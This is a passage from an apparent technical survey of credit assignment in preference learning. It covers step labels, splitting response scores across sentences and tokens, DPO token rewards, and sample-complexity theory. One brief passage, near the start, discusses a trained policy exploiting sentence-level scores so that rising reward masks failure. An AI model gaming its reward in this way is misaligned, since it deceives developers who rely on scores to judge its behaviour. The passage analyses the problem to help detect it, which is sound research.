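Rezaei Ravari and colleagues keep step scores for every solution, but they lower each wrong solution's score by the average score of the wrong solutions to the same problem. In the example with four numbers, this reduces the score from 0.736 to 0.093. Wrong solutions then receive no bonus on average, but the better ones still rank above the worse ones. A small model trained with this method reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% when trained on final answers alone.

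### Responses whose parts have no correct label

Process supervision works well in mathematics when people can agree on what counts as a mistake, and even then the graders need training and instructions. Ordinary advice often has no reference solution to consult, so step labels would have the same problem as marked passages.

Stopping at the first mistake also makes less sense outside a derivation. In the warm answer about sugar, the suggestion to swap the cake for fruit depends on the false claim, but the suggestion of a quiet corner doesn't. If both suggestions came after the claim, neither would get a label under Lightman and colleagues' rule, and both would count as incorrect under the rule Uesato and colleagues used. To be useful, labels for this kind of response have to show which later parts a mistake affects.

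Developers would also find it harder to notice when a policy was exploiting the scores. Tiwari and colleagues could see that something was wrong because they could count the correct answers. A developer who rewards each sentence of an answer for being supportive or insightful has no such count, and could mistake a rising score for success. To check, people would have to judge the new responses, preferably without seeing the sentence scores.

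The methods that combine the two signals give the final answer precedence over the step scores whenever possible, on the premise that it is more trustworthy. With ordinary responses, the overall rating may be less trustworthy than the ratings of the parts. A fact-checker can establish that the sentence about sugar is false, while the overall rating may come from a parent who believes it. If the overall rating always took precedence, training could restore the mistake the fact-checker had caught.

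## Dividing one score among sentences and tokens

Marks, step labels and separate scores all require extra work. It would take less work to collect only whole-response ratings and calculate from them how much each segment contributed.

Suppose a rater gives a score of 3 to a short version of the warm answer, with one sentence of sympathy, one that blames sugar and one that suggests a quiet corner. In that order, the sentences could be worth 1, 1 and 1, or 3, 0 and 0, or 1, −2 and 4. Each set adds up to 3, so we can't tell from the score which is right.

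More scores help if other answers combine the same kinds of sentence differently. If the sympathy and the suggestion of a quiet corner score 5 without the sentence about sugar, rather than 3 with it, that sentence is worth −2. If the sympathy and the sentence about sugar score −1 without the suggestion, the suggestion is worth 4, which leaves 1 for the sympathy. But if every sympathetic answer in the data also blamed sugar, the scores could not separate the effects of the two.

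Responses rarely repeat a sentence word for word, so a model also has to group sentences of the same kind, such as "the cake is to blame" and "sugar does this to children". The values it calculates depend partly on which sentences it groups together.

### The additive assumption

This arithmetic assumes that a response's value is the sum of its segments' values, much as the earlier model added up attributes. Most credit assignment methods assume something similar. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, trace the idea of learning step rewards from choices between whole sequences to the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Those experiments treated a video clip's value as the sum of the rewards at each moment. For text, the corresponding formula is

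$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i r(a_i) - \sum_j r(b_j)\Big)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the segments of the two responses.

The assumption fails when one segment changes the value of another. Suppose a suggestion is worth 1 point, a paraphrase of it is also worth 1, and an answer with both is still worth 1 because the repetition adds nothing. No pair of fixed values fits all three scores. The closest fit gives each sentence two-thirds of a point, which is too low for either sentence alone and adds up to four-thirds for an answer worth 1.

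W. Bradley Knox and colleagues have proposed instead that people judge a sequence of decisions by its regret, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available. Suppose two robots have each taken three steps, with the same penalty per step, without reaching their goal. Their total rewards are equal, but most people would prefer the robot that walked towards the goal to the one that walked away from it. In text, an apology may be the best sentence available after a mistake, so it adds no regret, even if the answer would have been better with neither. If people judge by regret, a developer who assumes they add up rewards will misinterpret the fitted scores.

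### Spreading a score by attention

The simplest methods divide up the score from an ordinary reward model. Such a model combines information from different tokens using attention weights, which determine how much each token feeds into the next stage of the calculation. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses these weights to divide the score. It takes the weights from the model's last layer at the point where the model produces the score, averages them over the layer's parallel attention units, and rescales them so that the weights on the response's tokens add up to 1. Each token then receives the score multiplied by its weight.

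They prove that a policy that is best under the divided reward is also best under the original one. This is reassuring about training, but it doesn't support this particular division. The shares of a response always add up to its score, so any such division would preserve the best policy, even one that gave the whole score to the first word.

The shares also can't show that a good response contains a bad sentence. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the total score. If the weights on the three sentences are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a score of 3 gives them shares of 0.6, 1.5 and 0.9. The false sentence about sugar gets the largest share, perhaps because the reward model weighted it heavily as a fault. And since the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary, subtracting 4 from every score would leave all the predicted choices unchanged but make all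 three shares negative.

Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training, which is useful to a developer but doesn't establish that the tokens with the largest shares are the ones people cared about. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) doubt that attention reliably reflects what each token contributed, and call it "ill-posed" to derive token rewards directly from one score. Their method replaces each sentence with alternatives, measures how the reward model's score changes, and uses the results to divide the score among the sentences. It then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. An AI judge compared the resulting model with one trained with attention shares, and preferred the new model in 51.5% of comparisons and the other in 38.0%. Replacing sentences tests more directly what affects the score, but it tests the reward model, not the rater. The final shares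 all have the same sign, so this method can't single out a harmful sentence in a good response either.

Taking differences between successive scores avoids the problem with signs. *RED* (2024) uses the reward model to score the response so far after every token and credits the token with the change in score, as Wu and colleagues did with toxicity after each sentence. If the score starts at 0, rises to 1 after the sympathy, falls to −1 after the sentence about sugar and ends at 3, the three sentences get 1, −2 and 4. But the method needs a reward model that can score unfinished answers, and ordinary reward models are trained only on complete ones.

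Qiu and colleagues tested this weakness with a sentence-level version. An AI judge compared a model trained by their own method, described below, with models trained in other ways. Their model won 58.5% of comparisons against a model trained on ordinary whole-response scores, and 76.5% against one trained on differences between an ordinary reward model's scores. Dividing the score this way therefore seems to have made training worse. The model trained on differences did only slightly better than one with no reinforcement learning, which lost to theirs 79.1% of the time.

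### Token rewards from DPO

DPO produces token scores as a by-product, since it scores a response by adding up how much more likely each token has become. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) treats each term as the token's reward:

$$r_t = \beta\,\big(\ln p(y_t) - \ln p_0(y_t)\big)$$

$p(y_t)$ is the trained model's probability for token $y_t$ given the preceding text, and $p_0(y_t)$ is the starting model's. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token whose probability has doubled gets a reward of about 0.07, and one whose probability has halved gets about −0.07. The paper interprets this reward as an advantage, which measures how good a choice is compared with the alternatives at that point, so it is closer to the regret account than to a share of the response's value.

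To test whether these rewards find mistakes, the researchers planted two errors in a summary, a higher salary and a more senior position. The DPO model's token rewards picked out both errors and stayed at similar levels elsewhere. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO's rewards distinguished much less between tokens in another example, where the question was which of five numbers comes first in descending order. DPO gave lower rewards to a few wrong tokens in the losing answer, such as "13", but otherwise spread the reward almost evenly. Jiang (2025) also reports this question in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*.

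Near-even rewards are unsurprising, because each training pair pushes up the log-probability of every token in the winning response equally. Differences between tokens can emerge only when the updates from many pairs reinforce or cancel each other. Still, each paper illustrates its claim with a single example, so we can't tell from either how often DPO finds the tokens that people object to.

The rewards also depend on when in training they are measured. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, found that the tokens with the largest rewards changed considerably during training. They suggest that the disproportionate weight on punctuation and line breaks in earlier work reflects an early stage of training.

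The totals also don't determine a unique set of token rewards. We could add 1 to the reward for "sugar" and subtract 1 from the reward for whatever token follows it, and every complete response would keep the same total. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and adopt the DPO formula as a convention. They use the size of each token's reward, along with the starting model's uncertainty, to decide how much the token should count in further training. For one model, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answer quality, from 40.8% with ordinary DPO to 50.6%, but lowered the score on another test, MT-Bench, from 8.2 to 6.9.

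### Fitting sentence scores to choices

Qiu and colleagues build the division into the reward model instead of applying it afterwards. A separate program splits each response into sentences. The reward model then produces a number $s_i$ for the text up to the end of sentence $i$, and the sentence's score is the change from the previous number. The response's score is a weighted sum of these changes:

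$$r(A) = \sum_i w_i\,(s_i - s_{i-1})$$

The model calculates the weights $w_i$ by comparing the text so far with the full response, and training fits the whole formula to choices between responses.

The choices constrain the intermediate numbers only if the weights differ. If the weights were all equal, those numbers would cancel, leaving only the number for the complete response minus the number for the prompt, and the model would be an ordinary whole-response reward model. Even with unequal weights, the choices constrain the intermediate numbers only through the weighted sum. A sentence with a score of 3 and a weight of 0.2 contributes as much as one with a score of 1 and a weight of 0.6, but a developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that raters valued the first sentence three times as much.

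The new reward model outperformed an ordinary one by 2.7% on RewardBench. The language model trained with it won 58.5% of comparisons with the one trained on whole-response scores, but only 51.4% after adjustment for length. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore have come from longer answers.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the sentence scores with an answer to a student who is thinking of dropping out. Two sentences of practical advice score well and a complaint that school is dull scores badly. The scores look sensible, but one example is weak evidence that they match people's judgments. In addition, the reward model was trained on choices from UltraFeedback, whose scores are AI-generated, so the method would at best recover an AI judge's preferences.

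### Sending each reward to its own tokens

When a response gets several rewards for different qualities, a developer can try to work out which tokens each reward applies to. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks such as writing database queries, where automatic checkers test the format, whether the query runs and whether it returns the right result. This requires more than a single overall rating, but nobody has to mark the tokens.

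Each checker relies on some information, such as the required format or a reference query. The researchers feed the policy its own finished response twice, once with all this information in the prompt and once with one checker's information removed. They measure how much the policy's prediction at each position changes, and call this the token's relevance to that checker. The token's share of the checker's reward is then multiplied by

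$$(1-b) + b\,\frac{\text{relevance of the token}}{\text{average relevance in the response}}$$

where $b$ controls how strongly the reward follows relevance. If $b$ is 0.5, a token with five times the average relevance gets three times the usual reward or penalty, and a token with no relevance gets half. In one query that wrongly used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", most of the penalty for the wrong result fell on that comparison.

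Average accuracy across six tests of database queries was 68.6% for a small model, up from 67.3% when each reward was spread evenly, and 73.2% for a larger one, up from 71.6%. Again, these figures measure improvement in the trained model, not whether the token scores are correct.

For the answer about sugar, the checker's information might be a statement that sugar doesn't cause hyperactivity. Adding it to the prompt should change the policy's predictions at the false sentence. It might also change them at the suggestion to swap the cake for fruit, which depends on the false belief. That could help, since step labels that stop at the first mistake miss such connections. But relevance measures where the information changes the policy's predictions, which may not be where a reader would object.

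### Training results as evidence

A division of the score can improve training without being correct. More frequent rewards may make learning more stable, and almost any division that favours informative words over filler might help. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each token raised or lowered a reasoning step's reward. One version of the method rewarded the tokens that raised it and penalized those that lowered it. Another ignored the direction and gave the largest rewards to the most influential tokens of a correct step, even if they had lowered the step's reward. The second version trained better, although the first described each token's effect more faithfully if the estimated directions were accurate.

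A better test would be to compare the scores with labels that people have given to individual segments. Uesato and colleagues did this and found that a reward model trained on final answers agreed with human step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained to judge whole attempts at a task, with a reward only for the final verdict, became better at locating the first wrong step. The accuracy of three models rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on tasks where AI agents take actions, and by more in mathematics. The paper's explanation for the difference is that an agent may fail because it left out an action or gathered too little evidence, so no step is clearly wrong.

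These labels record whether a step is correct, not whether people like it. To test a method on preferences, a developer could check whether it gives lower scores to the passages that CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked as disliked than to the unmarked text around them. The annotators often marked different passages, so even a perfect method would match any one person's marks only roughly.

### How much data totals require

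Two theoretical results seem to disagree about whether step labels are necessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from totals is not much harder than learning from step rewards, provided the data cover the relevant situations well. Their method looks for a step reward function whose sums match the observed totals, then uses it as if somebody had labelled the steps. For any policy, the error in its estimated value is at most about

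$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

times a constant. Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The coverage number $C$ compares the policy with the data. If it is 10, the policy never takes a particular step in a particular situation more than ten times as often as the data do. The proof assumes that the total really is a sum and that the true reward function is among the candidates.

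Errors in the step scores can cancel within an attempt. Suppose the fitted scores overrate the opening of an attempt by 1 and underrate the rest by 1, so the total is right. If the data contain many different openings that lead to the same situation, the same continuations follow all of them. The totals can then be right only if the scores overrate all those openings by about the same amount. Such an error moves credit between the steps before the situation and the steps after it, without changing which attempts look best. The theorem therefore permits wrong step scores, as long as they give nearly the right totals.

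Jia and colleagues extend the result to choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The error bound then has an extra factor of $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total. This factor is about 7 when $V$ is 1 and about 400 when $V$ is 3. It grows because when one response nearly always wins, it is hard to tell from the choices how much better that response is.

For language models, the coverage condition is the main difficulty. If the situation is all the text written so far, two responses with different openings never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole responses. If a policy is 1.1 times as likely as the data to choose each of 100 tokens, it is nearly 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole response. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement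 Learning?*, note that weaker coverage conditions could take account of which reward functions are possible. Such conditions might help if a reward model can recognize the same kind of sentence in different responses.

Ren and Xie also show that the number of attempts needed depends heavily on whether the total is a sum. If it is, the number grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, $H$, so doubling the steps multiplies it by 16. If an attempt succeeds only when every step succeeds, the number can grow as $2^H$, even with good coverage. With 20 steps and two options at each, only one of them right, random attempts succeed about once in a million times, and each failure before the first success reveals almost nothing. With step labels, a handful of attempts would reveal the right option at each step.

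If the learner has to collect its own data, learning from totals can require much more data than learning from step rewards, even when the totals are sums. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a two-step problem where the data needed grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward when learning from totals, but only with the square of that number when learning from step rewards.

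### Steps far from the outcome

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks a different question, which is how many outcomes it takes to tell whether one particular step was valid. The model compares two possibilities that differ only at step $t$ of $H$. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the situation immediately after the step is under the two possibilities. Each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of that difference, because different situations can lead to the same next one. To tell the possibilities apart with a total error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, when the remaining difference is small, the number of outcomes must be at least

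$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

The number of outcomes needed grows exponentially with a step's distance from the outcome. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, a million outcomes are enough for steps up to about 110 places from the end if $\eta$ is 0.9, but only for those within about 32 places if $\eta$ is 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps when $\eta$ is 0.9. Checking the work partway through helps much more, because each step's distance is then measured to the next check.

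Emadi says Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this setting because coverage gets exponentially worse as the number of steps grows. Their goals also differ, since Emadi wants a correct verdict on a particular step, while Jia and colleagues want a policy whose expected total reward is nearly as high as possible. Such a policy doesn't require a correct score for every step. For example, Jia and colleagues prove that replacing the true step rewards with the advantages of any policy leaves the best policy unchanged, although the individual numbers can be quite different.

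The loss of information that makes a distant step hard to judge also limits how much that step can affect the outcome. In the example with $\eta$ at 0.9, Emadi's bound implies that a step 110 places from the end changes the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Misjudging that step therefore matters little to a developer who cares only about success, though many such mistakes could add up. If the developer wants sound reasoning throughout, it would still be useful to know whether the step is faulty.

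The reason for the small effect matters too. A mistake may never be important if later steps usually repair it. But if later steps usually fail anyway, it makes little difference now and could decide the outcome once the policy gets better at those steps. Ren and Xie's result about tasks where every step must succeed shows how hard it can be to learn from outcomes in that situation.

Emadi's bound fits a final answer better than a rating of a whole response. It assumes that the outcome depends only on the situation at the end, as when a program checks the last number in a calculation. A rater who reads the whole warm answer sees the sentence about sugar directly, even if it comes first. That sentence's effect on the rating fades with distance only if the rater skims or forgets it, or if later sentences change how the rater interprets it.
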